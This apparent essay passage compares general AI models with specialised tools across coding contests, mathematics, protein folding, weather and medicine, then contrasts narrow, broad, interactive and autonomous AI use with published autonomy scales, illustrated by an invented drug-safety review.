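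Intelligence could still help by improving the choice of what to test. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials, a company has to test ten, on average, for each one that reaches patients. If better targets and molecules raised the rate to two in ten, it would have to test only five, though each trial would take just as long. This is probably the best reply to the objection, and it depends on framing the problem correctly, which is where the argument for general systems began.

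Simulation might replace some experiments. For more than twenty years, Hassabis has wanted to build a virtual cell so that researchers could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory mainly to confirm them. But a simulation needs data to learn from. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had collected over decades at great expense, and Hassabis says there were only just enough of them. Nobody has a comparable record of everything that happens inside a living cell, and producing one will require more experiments. Perhaps no amount of reasoning about the data available at the time could have shown that the drug verubecestat would fail.

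Other limits are political, because people may understand a problem and still disagree about what to do. Healthcare and climate change, both on OpenAI's list, have limits of this kind. A new drug does little for patients who cannot afford it, and engineers already know several ways to generate electricity without burning coal. Governments argue about who should pay, which industries should shrink and how much people alive now owe to later generations. A general system could work out the consequences of each choice, but it could not make voters in a coal-mining region willing to lose their jobs.

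Technical progress can still make a political problem easier to solve. Hassabis hopes that AI will lead to breakthroughs in fusion and solar power, and if clean energy became much cheaper than coal, governments would have less to argue about. But finding a better material for solar cells might take only a specialised tool, because the problem meets all three of his conditions if researchers have enough data.

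## Do general systems outperform specialised tools?

A specialised tool might be enough to find a better solar-cell material, but a general system might do the job just as well. Some people expect a system with very broad training to apply what it learns from each task to the others, making hand-built methods unnecessary. Goldfeder and colleagues defend the opposite view, that a system with limited resources does best if it concentrates them on one task.

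### Transfer and interference

Training on one task can improve a system's performance on another, which researchers call transfer. For example, remembering which character in a story has the key and remembering the value of a variable in a computer program both involve keeping track of changes, so practice at one may help with the other. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a related argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He observed that methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject.

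Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but don't think it favours generality. As computers improve, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but Goldfeder and colleagues expect the system to benefit from working only on proteins. One reason is negative transfer, in which tasks compete for space in a network or require conflicting changes to it.

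A toy network with one adjustable number can show both effects. Suppose its error on a task is the square of the distance between that number and the task's ideal value. If the ideal is 2 for one task and 6 for another, the best compromise is 4, which leaves an error of 4 on each task. Two separate networks would have no error. But if the ideal is 4 for both tasks, and the developers have only ten noisy examples of each, a shared network can learn from all twenty and will usually get closer to 4 than a separate one.

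A larger network can avoid the compromise by storing both values and using the right one for each task. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar theorem. If a general model predicts as well as possible across a mixture of tasks, it also matches every specialist on each task. This is because a shortfall on a task can't be negative, so the average shortfall is zero only if every shortfall is zero. Real models always fall somewhat short, though, and the theorem doesn't show which tasks will suffer.

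Experiments on whether narrow training improves general reasoning have had mixed results. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a chain touch. Its average score on ten tests of other kinds of reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, with gains on all ten. Training on the same questions with mismatched answers lowered the average slightly, so practice with the format does not explain the gain. However, the protein questions did not help Gemma-4-12B, a model from a different family.

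*Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that the same base model lost accuracy when it was taught to produce whole protein structures. Its score on 350 hard exam questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. In the first experiment, the researchers had left the original network unchanged and trained small additions to it, but in the second they retrained the whole network. The tests and training data also differed, so we can't be sure what caused the loss, but the training method may matter as much as the skill being added.

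Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry could match a protein specialist, unless it becomes specialised internally, for example by sending different tasks to different parts of its network. Many large models contain such parts. The exception for internal specialisation makes the claim hard to test, because any general model that beats a specialist could be described as a collection of specialists. For a customer, such a model is still a general system.

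### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares how a system that used hand-built contest strategies and a later general model performed on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI is a programming competition for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and get partial credit for solving subtasks.

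OpenAI trained o1, a general model, to reason through problems by rewarding successful attempts. It then gave a specialised version, o1-ioi, more training on programming and a strategy for the contest. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, generated test inputs, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks.

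The later model, o3, read each problem whole instead of using this strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each one, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its answers with those of a faster one.

| System | Preparation | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
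|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning training | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | Extra programming training and a hand-built strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | More general training | 2,724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it. Choosing 50 submissions at random would have earned it 156 points on average, 57 fewer than its selection strategy did.

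This comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power and on newer data, and ran it after the contest was over. The CodeForces ratings suggest that specialisation helped a given model a lot. Extra programming training raised o1's rating by 134 points, and hand-built selection methods raised it by another 407. But o3, the next general model, scored a further 510 points higher without those methods.

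General models have since improved greatly. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said the company used general reasoning models, trained none of them for the contest, and built no special harness for it.

In July 2026, another OpenAI system won the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals with 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness that let it use more computation. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won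 the division for open-ended optimisation problems, where it had come second the year before.

Specialised systems have improved too. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, compared with 498.27 for the best student. The system kept to the contest's time and submission limits, but the run was unofficial and unsupervised and used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors. The result therefore shows what the whole system can achieve, but not how it would compare with a student or another model given equal computing power.

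NVIDIA had also made last-minute changes for the contest, such as generating 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 in the final round. Without these changes, the system averaged 521.7 in five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The contest score is within that range, so it doesn't show that the changes helped.

Ficek and colleagues' tests on the previous year's IOI are more useful for comparing specialised and general models, because each model's score is its average for a single attempt.

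| Model | Type | IOI 2025 score, single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano, before contest training | Small general model | 21.7% |
| Nemotron Nano, after contest training | Small specialised model | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra, before contest training | Large general model | 45.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra, trained on GLM-5.2's solutions | Large specialised model | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Large general model | 66.0% |

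After training on programming problems, Nano beat a general model with about 18 times as many parameters. But the specialised version of Ultra scored below GLM-5.2, the general model whose worked solutions it was trained on. Specialisation improved the models, but in Ultra's case it did not make up for starting with a weaker one.

Hand-built selection methods can also help general models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level at IOI 2025 (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks them, much as o1-ioi's method did.

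### Mathematics

In 2024, DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives facts about geometric figures. People first translated the problems into formal language for the systems. Together, the two solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours in total.

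A year later, general models read the problems in ordinary language. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six and scored 35 points, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). An experimental OpenAI model also solved five, without any tools. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whom Willison quotes, said it did so "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose training. Google's approach was less purely general, because Google gave Deep Think a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems.

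By 2026, the best general models could solve all six problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results for five models in several harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six even in the company's ordinary coding agent. GLM-5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which was enough for gold. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in either of these harnesses, so a better harness could not always make up for a weaker model. The grading was unofficial. Other AI models checked the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed those checks.

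That year, official graders marked a specialised system, a Nemotron model trained for olympiad mathematics. It earned 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, after about 4,800 hours of processor time, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems, but Asharq Al-Awsat reports that they did not publish enough about their models, computing resources or number of attempts for an independent comparison. We can't tell from these results which approach makes better use of computing power.

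Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the problems change. The gold cutoff was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. Still, general models clearly improved from year to year and no longer needed people to translate the problems.

Formal proofs in Lean have been harder for general models to produce on their own. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) compares several systems on Lean-Eval, a set of 304 research-level theorems. GPT-5.6 alone proved 112, while AxiomProver, a system built for theorem proving, proved 246. GPT-5.6 reached 251 with a workflow that had it solve problems, review its work, keep notes and verify its proofs. Its lead of five theorems is small, and although it did not need specialised training, it did need a workflow specialised for mathematics and a program to check its proofs.

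### Protein structures

AlphaFold is Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, often from other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold's designers built its network to combine many such clues into a three-dimensional structure.

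For *Calpha*, Liu and colleagues asked four leading chat models to predict protein structures by writing coordinates for one atom in each building block. The models had no tools, so they could not run AlphaFold or a similar program. The test used 180 proteins in three sets of 60. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the prediction has the right overall shape.

| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Structures released in early 2025 |
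|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Calpha | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The chat models' predicted structures were little better than a random chain. The models returned readable coordinates for 707 of 720 requests, so formatting errors don't explain the result. ESMFold, a specialised program that needs only a single protein sequence, did far better. Liu and colleagues did not test AlphaFold, which is usually more accurate than ESMFold. Gemini was no substitute for a structure predictor in this test, although Google may have moved its AlphaFold researchers to work on it.

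Liu and colleagues combined the two kinds of system in another way in Calpha, connecting Qwen3.5-9B to two specialised networks, one that analyses the protein sequence and another that turns Qwen's internal signals into coordinates. Most of the folding ability probably comes from these networks, since a version whose coordinate network started untrained did much worse. On longer proteins, Calpha was less accurate than a system that used the two specialised networks without Qwen, but the two systems were trained differently, so Qwen may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

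*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) had the language model do more of the folding. It kept a specialised network for reading the sequence but used only a very simple final step to turn the language model's internal signals into coordinates. On the full FoldBench set, RumiFold scored 0.840, against 0.832 for a dedicated predictor of similar trained size. ESMFold scored 0.869 on the same set in Liu and colleagues' tests. A general model can therefore learn to fold proteins about as well as some specialised programs, but only with special training and help from a specialised network.

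Learning to fold proteins also helped RumiFold predict what a protein does. It scored 0.683 on a test of this, while a similar model that had not learned to fold scored 0.638. Training on one task can therefore improve performance on a related one, although Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise the drawbacks of combining tasks.

### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, the main contest so far has been between two kinds of specialised system. Weather agencies traditionally use the laws of physics to simulate the atmosphere on supercomputers. In 2023, DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier to predict the next six hours, then repeats this to forecast up to ten days ahead. DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures of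 accuracy, and that a ten-day forecast took under a minute on a single AI chip.

GraphCast's results favoured learning over hand-built equations, as Sutton would have expected, but GraphCast is still a narrow system. It also depends on the older methods, because it was trained on records that a physical simulation had helped to fill in and needs a similar estimate of the current weather as a starting point. The European forecasting centre has run its own learned model alongside its physical one since 2025.

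A language model would struggle to forecast global weather by writing out numbers. GraphCast predicts 227 values at each of about a million points around the globe, or roughly 235 million numbers for every six-hour step. At 100 numbers a second, writing out one step would take 27 days. A general model can, however, pass on a specialised model's forecast. Google has used its WeatherNext models to supply forecasts to the Gemini app, so Gemini can help users plan around the weather without simulating the atmosphere.

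Breadth can still help within a single subject. Microsoft first trained its Aurora model on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths. Aurora is broader than a program that forecasts only waves, but much narrower than a system that can also do unrelated tasks, such as explaining a tax form.

### Medicine

Specialised and general language models score much closer to each other on written medical questions. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) tests models on psychiatric tasks such as diagnosis, treatment and exam questions. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine from its general Gemma models, averaged 78.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, averaged 80.2%.

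The averages don't show how results varied by task. MedGemma was strong at classifying cases and recalling medical knowledge, but it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on sequences of related questions, where the best general models reached about 96%. Another AI model judged the open-ended answers by comparing them with reference answers. The results show how well models write about psychiatric cases, but the study did not test whether patients would do better with the models' advice.

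Comparing models of different sizes makes it hard to tell whether specialisation helped. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) offers a better comparison by testing biomedical models against the general models they were built from, using questions that require critical reading of medical research. MedGemma and the general Gemma 3 got similar scores, and in several other pairs the general model did better. Extra medical training apparently added little to this skill.

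Studies in other areas of science often have the same problem, because the models they compare differ in size. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four specialised ones averaged 25.0%, but the groups also differed in size and training. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a very large general model that scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, where a specialised biology model scored 2.57. Both had learned from the same underlying biological data, so the general model clearly made better use of it, possibly because it was much larger.

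### Replace the tool, keep it or operate it

General models have largely replaced specially trained models in contest programming and olympiad mathematics, but specialised tools remain better at protein folding and weather forecasting. People can use both if the general model can operate the specialised tool for them.

In the Virtual Lab, a 2025 example from Stanford University, researchers had general language models play scientists from different fields and plan how to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A human researcher gave high-level guidance. The language models chose the approach and wrote code to use specialised programs. They relied on one of these, AlphaFold-Multimer, to predict how proteins fit together. The team produced 92 designs, and laboratory tests found two with promising binding to newer variants.

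The general model has to recognise when a tool is needed. In tests of *Calpha*, the model activated its structure predictor every time for four ways of asking for a structure, and about 96% to 98% of the time for a fifth. When asked a protein question that needed only a written answer, it activated the predictor in at most 1.4% of cases. But this model had only one special function to choose from, and a wider range of tasks makes the choice harder. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most agents did 10% to 30% worse in a general setting than in one designed for a single kind of task.

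Errors can also build up when a general model uses a specialised tool. Suppose the model picks the right tool and gives it the right input 95% of the time, and the tool is then right 98% of the time. The combination succeeds about 93% of the time. An expert who can use the tool directly would do better without the model, but the model would greatly help someone who doesn't know the tool exists.

The type of data is probably the best guide to whether a general model can replace a specialised tool. Programs, proofs and psychiatric case notes are all text, and language models are trained on many examples of each. Protein coordinates and the state of the atmosphere are large sets of numbers with spatial structure, and a network designed for them can use that structure directly. This could change as developers train general models on more kinds of data, as RumiFold shows.

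General models also benefit when answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program against test cases or check a Lean proof, so developers can reward correct answers automatically during training, and a finished system can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best. Biologists can train a model against known protein structures, but confirming a new prediction in a laboratory may take months, so a reliable first answer matters more. A psychiatric treatment plan is even harder to check, because experts may disagree about it.

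Cost matters most when people repeat the same task many times. Suppose a company sorts ten million messages a month. A general model that costs half a cent per message would cost $50,000 a month, while a small specialised one at a hundredth of a cent would cost $1,000. If the specialised model cost $200,000 to build, it would pay for itself in just over four months. At 10,000 messages a month, the company would save only $49 a month and would need more than 300 years to recover the $200,000.

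A cheaper narrow model also has to be accurate enough, which is most likely when there are few possible answers. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) tests Jev, a specialised model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Jev was the most accurate model on two of the multiple-choice tests, but its advantage depended strongly on which abilities the task required.

Where mistakes are dangerous, a specialised tool has an advantage because researchers can test it thoroughly for its one job. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with a specialised AI program found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A general model might eventually do as well, but a good average score on medical questions would not be enough to show it. A hospital would want a similar trial of that model, and might need to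 repeat some of the testing whenever the developer released a new version.

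## What changes from narrow to broad, interactive and autonomous use?

A hospital that has chosen software for reading breast scans still has to decide how to use it. Radiologists could consult the software after forming their own opinion of each scan, or they could let it clear the least suspicious scans without anyone looking at them. In the second case, the hospital would be trusting the same software with much more of the work.

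People use AI in roughly four ways. In narrow use, a person applies a system to one fixed task. In broad use, a person applies one system to many unrelated tasks, one request at a time. In interactive use, the person and the system work on a task together over many exchanges and correct each other. In autonomous use, a person sets a goal, and the system plans and carries out the work and reports back when it finishes or needs help.

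| Use | Who chooses the task? | Who divides it into steps? | When does a person intervene? | Who checks the result? | What must the system be able to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The person, once, in advance | The person, who gives the system one step | When setting it up, and in doubtful cases | The person, case by case or by sampling | One task, reliably |
| Broad | The person, afresh for each request | The person | Between requests | The person, answer by answer | Many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones |
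| Interactive | The person, though both may revise it | Both | Throughout | Both, with the person deciding | Remember earlier decisions, accept corrections and make them |
| Autonomous | The person sets the goal, and the system picks tasks that serve it | The system | At the start, and when the system asks | The system along the way, the person at the end | Plan, use tools, recover from mistakes, recognise when to ask |

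### One drug review, done four ways

Suppose a drug company wants to know whether its new blood pressure drug damages the liver. (The drug and all the figures are invented.) Its safety team has 40,000 reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Although nobody knows it yet, 400 of the reports describe liver damage.

In narrow use, the team runs a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It flags any report that might describe liver damage, including ones that mention only yellow eyes or dark urine. If it flags 95% of the 400 real cases and 2% of the other reports, people have to read 1,172 reports (380 real cases and 792 false alarms) instead of 40,000. At two minutes each, that takes about 39 hours rather than 1,333. The team chose the question and reads every flagged report, so false alarms do little harm. The 20 missed cases are more worrying because they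 are hidden among 38,828 unflagged reports, and a random check of 1,000 of those would probably find none of them.

The classifier can't help with anything else, so in broad use the team takes its other questions to a general model. A pharmacologist asks it to translate a Japanese doctor's letter, then to explain an unfamiliar blood test, and later to summarise a clinical trial and write the code for a chart. The model has to handle all these requests, but it treats each as a separate job. The pharmacologist decides what to ask next and combines the answers herself. If the model finds 12 patients with liver damage in one trial and 30 "events" in another, she needs to notice that one patient can have several events, so adding the two numbers would not give a number of patients.

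In interactive use, she and the model work on the review itself, starting from the 380 confirmed reports. The model suggests grouping them by how far a certain liver enzyme rose in the patient's blood. She agrees, but points out that some patients were also taking large doses of paracetamol, which can damage the liver by itself, and asks the model to count those patients separately. While counting, the model finds that 45 patients appear twice because their doctors had also sent reports. She had overlooked these duplicates, which reduce the number of patients to 335. To work like this, a model has to apply each correction everywhere it matters and object when the evidence conflicts with a request.

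In autonomous use, the team gives an agent the goal, a deadline five days away, and access to the reports, the trial data and the scientific literature. The agent decides to look for earlier studies, compare patients on this drug with patients on similar drugs, and test whether larger doses do more harm. It writes the programs it needs and drops a line of work that produces nothing useful. It contacts the team once, because a journal requires a password, and delivers its report on the fifth day.

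The team now has to judge finished work whose steps it did not choose. Suppose that on the first day the agent excluded every report without a blood test. This removes patients who died before anyone could take their blood, although it looks like a sensible way to exclude doubtful cases. All the later calculations use the reduced set, so the final figures agree with one another and nothing looks wrong. To find the mistake, somebody would have to read the record of the agent's decisions.

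Long unattended jobs also require each step to be very reliable. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 independent steps right, it has only about a 37% chance of getting them all right. If a person checks after every ten steps and catches any mistake, a mistake can spoil ten steps at most. Interactive use provides this protection, but it takes a lot of the person's time, and the work stops when the person does.

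### Where the order comes from

Nobody appears to have published this exact four-step sequence, which combines several published scales designed for different purposes. The closest four-step list comes from the investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who described four waves of AI in Fortune (2018). His last wave is called "autonomous A.I.", but it resembles the last step here mostly in name. In Lee's third wave, AI takes in sights and sounds through cameras and other sensors, and in his fourth, machines move around and handle objects. An agent that reviews drug reports for a week would not belong to the fourth wave, because it does no physical work.

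### Ten levels of automation

The oldest of the scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, but engineers did not know how to build a robot that could handle unfamiliar jobs alone. A practical design therefore had to divide the work between an operator on the surface and a computer, and the scale lists ten ways to do so.

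| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to giving the computer an action to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
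| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to tell the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

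The middle of the scale separates arrangements that are easy to confuse. Suppose a program in the drug review wants to delete a duplicate report. At level 5 it waits for the pharmacologist's approval, so nothing happens while she is at lunch. At level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects in time, so she could miss the chance to stop a mistake if she is at lunch. From level 7 upwards she can only find out afterwards, and at level 9 she might never find out.

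A machine can also be at different levels for different tasks. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens applied the levels separately to collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the liver classifier does nearly all of the analysis but chooses no action beyond raising a flag.

In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that shows how far a simple machine could get on this scale. An operator first taught a mechanical arm to remove a nut from a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, made a half-turn and pulled. Strong resistance meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and tried again. If the nut came free, the arm dropped it in a box. The operator could save the sequence under one button and from then on press it and watch, ready to take back control by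 pulling on a joystick.

The arm worked without help once it had started, but a person had planned every step. It could vary the number of turns to suit the nut, but could not decide that the bolt needed oil. The agent in the drug review also works without help, but it makes its own plan. Sheridan and Verplank's levels don't separate these two cases clearly, because the levels mainly concern who selects and approves an action. They also don't account for breadth, since each level describes one job at a time.

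### Suleyman's interactive phase

In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had gone on to build a chatbot called Pi, described three waves of AI to MIT Technology Review. The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about to be eclipsed by ‘interactive AI’* reports his account. In the first, computers learned to classify images, sound and text. In the second, they learned to generate them. The third would be "the interactive phase", in which people talk to an AI and it gets things done for them.

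Classification corresponds fairly well to narrow use, and chatbots from the generative wave made broad use common. But Suleyman's third wave goes well beyond interactive use. In the part of the interview that the Genetic Literacy Project (2023) reprinted, he says a user will give the AI "a general, high-level goal", and it will use its tools and talk to other people and other AIs to achieve it. This is autonomous use in which the user gives orders through conversation. In the drug review, a pharmacologist who told the system by voice to investigate the liver reports and then left it to work alone would be using "interactive AI" in Suleyman's sense, even though she would interact with it very little.

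### The AI's role and the user's role

Morris and colleagues, whose grid rates AI systems by performance and generality, put autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, defined by the AI's role in a person's work. At Level 0 there is no AI, as when somebody sketches with a pencil. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for minor parts of a task that the person fully controls, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3 it is a collaborator, and at Level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the smaller jobs. At Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. In 2023, Morris and colleagues thought that no system had yet made Level 5 possible.

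Morris and colleagues argue that better capabilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy without forcing anyone to use them. A company could have an AI that can run the whole drug review and still ask it only for summaries. They also think people will sometimes want no AI at all. When self-driving cars are common, learners may still need an ordinary car for practice, and examiners may need one for driving tests.

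Morris and colleagues' own examples don't always fit their levels. They illustrate Level 4 with AI used for scientific discovery, such as protein folding. But a biologist using AlphaFold still leads the research, choosing a protein, giving the program its sequence, and deciding what to do with the predicted structure. That sounds more like Level 1 or 2. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold's performance as superhuman, and they seem to have let that rating influence a scale meant to measure autonomy.

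Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the person's role instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", so developers can choose how autonomous to make an agent built on any given model. To illustrate this, they imagine an agent with the same model, tools and request at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT.

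| User's role | Who plans? | What can the user do? | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Direct all the work | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| Collaborator | Both | Edit anything and take over any part | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Give advice and request changes | The user advises on which studies deserve a closer look |
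| Approver | The agent | Remove obstacles and approve important actions | The user supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
| Observer | The agent | Watch, or switch the agent off | The agent produces the whole report alone |

When the user acts as a consultant, the agent asks what format the report should take. With an approver, the agent chooses a short document with bullet points and asks only for a yes or no, offering other formats if the user says no. An approver has less work, but Feng and colleagues worry that a bored one may start approving everything without reading it.

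Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure autonomy. An examiner first gives the agent a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent falls short of the required score, the examiner adds approvals, then advice, and then closer collaboration, until it passes. Suppose our drug-review agent has to find 90% of the known cases of liver damage. It finds 70% alone, 78% when someone approves its actions and 93% when someone also comments on its plan, so it would be rated at the consultant level.

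This test doesn't measure quite what Feng and colleagues defined. One agent might need advice because it plans badly, while another might plan well but stop for advice because its developers told it to. Both could be rated at the consultant level, though only the second rating reflects a design decision. A company that wanted to give its agent more independence would need to know which kind it had, because it could remove the second agent's instruction to ask for advice in a minute but might have to replace the first with a better model.

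### OpenAI's five stages

According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which relied on a Bloomberg report, OpenAI had told its staff by July 2024 about its own list of five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The company placed its systems at the chatbot stage, close to the next one. PYMNTS, drawing on the same report, adds that reasoners would solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that agents could spend several days acting for a user.

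Each of these steps changes something different. A reasoner performs better than a chatbot, and an agent acts more independently than either. An innovator is defined by the kind of work it does, helping to invent things, rather than by how independent it is. A system that can do the work of an organization needs breadth, skill and autonomy.

Systems also don't have to reach the stages in this order. An agent that monitors prices for three days and buys a plane ticket when they fall doesn't need the ability of someone with a doctorate. In the Virtual Lab at Stanford, language models helped invent new nanobodies with high-level guidance from a human researcher. That is arguably innovation, but the models didn't have to act on their own for several days.

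Axios says that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google's mention that AI might act without human direction. This is literally true of Google's performance levels, which Morris and colleagues proposed, but their paper also includes a separate scale of autonomy. The claim is harder to defend for OpenAI's list, whose third level is systems that take actions.

### Where the scales disagree

| Scale | Narrow use | Broad use | Interactive use | Autonomous use | Steps that don't fit |
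|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Any level | No step for breadth | Levels 2 to 5, roughly | Levels 7 to 10 | Level 6 is on the border |
| Suleyman | Classification | Generative | No separate step | "Interactive" | None |
| Morris and colleagues | Usually tool | Consultant | Collaborator | Expert, agent | No AI |
| OpenAI | No step | Chatbots, reasoners | No separate step | Agents | Innovators, organizations |
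| Feng and colleagues | No step | Operator | Collaborator | Approver, observer | Consultant falls between two uses |

The scales match only approximately, but they agree on some points. Those of Sheridan and Verplank, Morris and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all begin with a person in control and gradually transfer decisions to the machine. Suleyman and OpenAI also expect systems to learn to talk before they act for people. Both of their lists therefore give some support to the sequence from broad to autonomous use. They give less support to the interactive step, since neither list makes working together a separate stage.

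The scales differ more on what full autonomy means. For Morris and colleagues, an agent at the highest level works without continuous supervision but still consults people when appropriate. For Feng and colleagues, the user at the highest level can't give the agent any input, only watch it or switch it off. Because the agent in our drug review asked the team for a password, Feng and colleagues would put it one level below their top level, while Morris and colleagues could place it at theirs. Sheridan and Verplank's top level goes further than either, because the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

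The word "consultant" can mislead because researchers use it differently. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that does nothing until somebody asks for its help. In Feng and colleagues' usage, the consultant is the person, and the agent leads the work. A contract that required "consultant-level" AI could therefore mean either of two very different arrangements.

### Is this one ladder?

Moving from narrow to broad use adds more kinds of task, while moving to interactive or autonomous use changes how the person and the system divide the work. Both narrow and broad use can be interactive or autonomous, so the four kinds of use don't form a single progression.

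| | Person directs each step | Person and system work together | System works on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | A classifier scores a report when a pharmacologist opens it | A student trains with a chess program | An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude |
| Many tasks | A chatbot answers separate questions | A pharmacologist and a model refine a drug review | An agent runs the review for five days |

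An autopilot is autonomous but narrow. The pilot chooses an altitude, and the autopilot compares it with the actual altitude many times a second and moves the control surfaces on the tail to reduce the difference. It may do this for hours without anyone approving the adjustments, but it can't answer a question about the weather at the destination. Morris and colleagues would likewise count even a fully self-driving car as narrow AI, though one that drives better than nearly all people.

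Autonomous machines are also much older than broad ones. In June 1914, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past judges near Paris with his hands in the air and his mechanic out on the wing, while gyroscopes kept the aircraft level. General-purpose chatbots came more than a century later. So the sequence of the four uses doesn't match the order in which machines in general became available.

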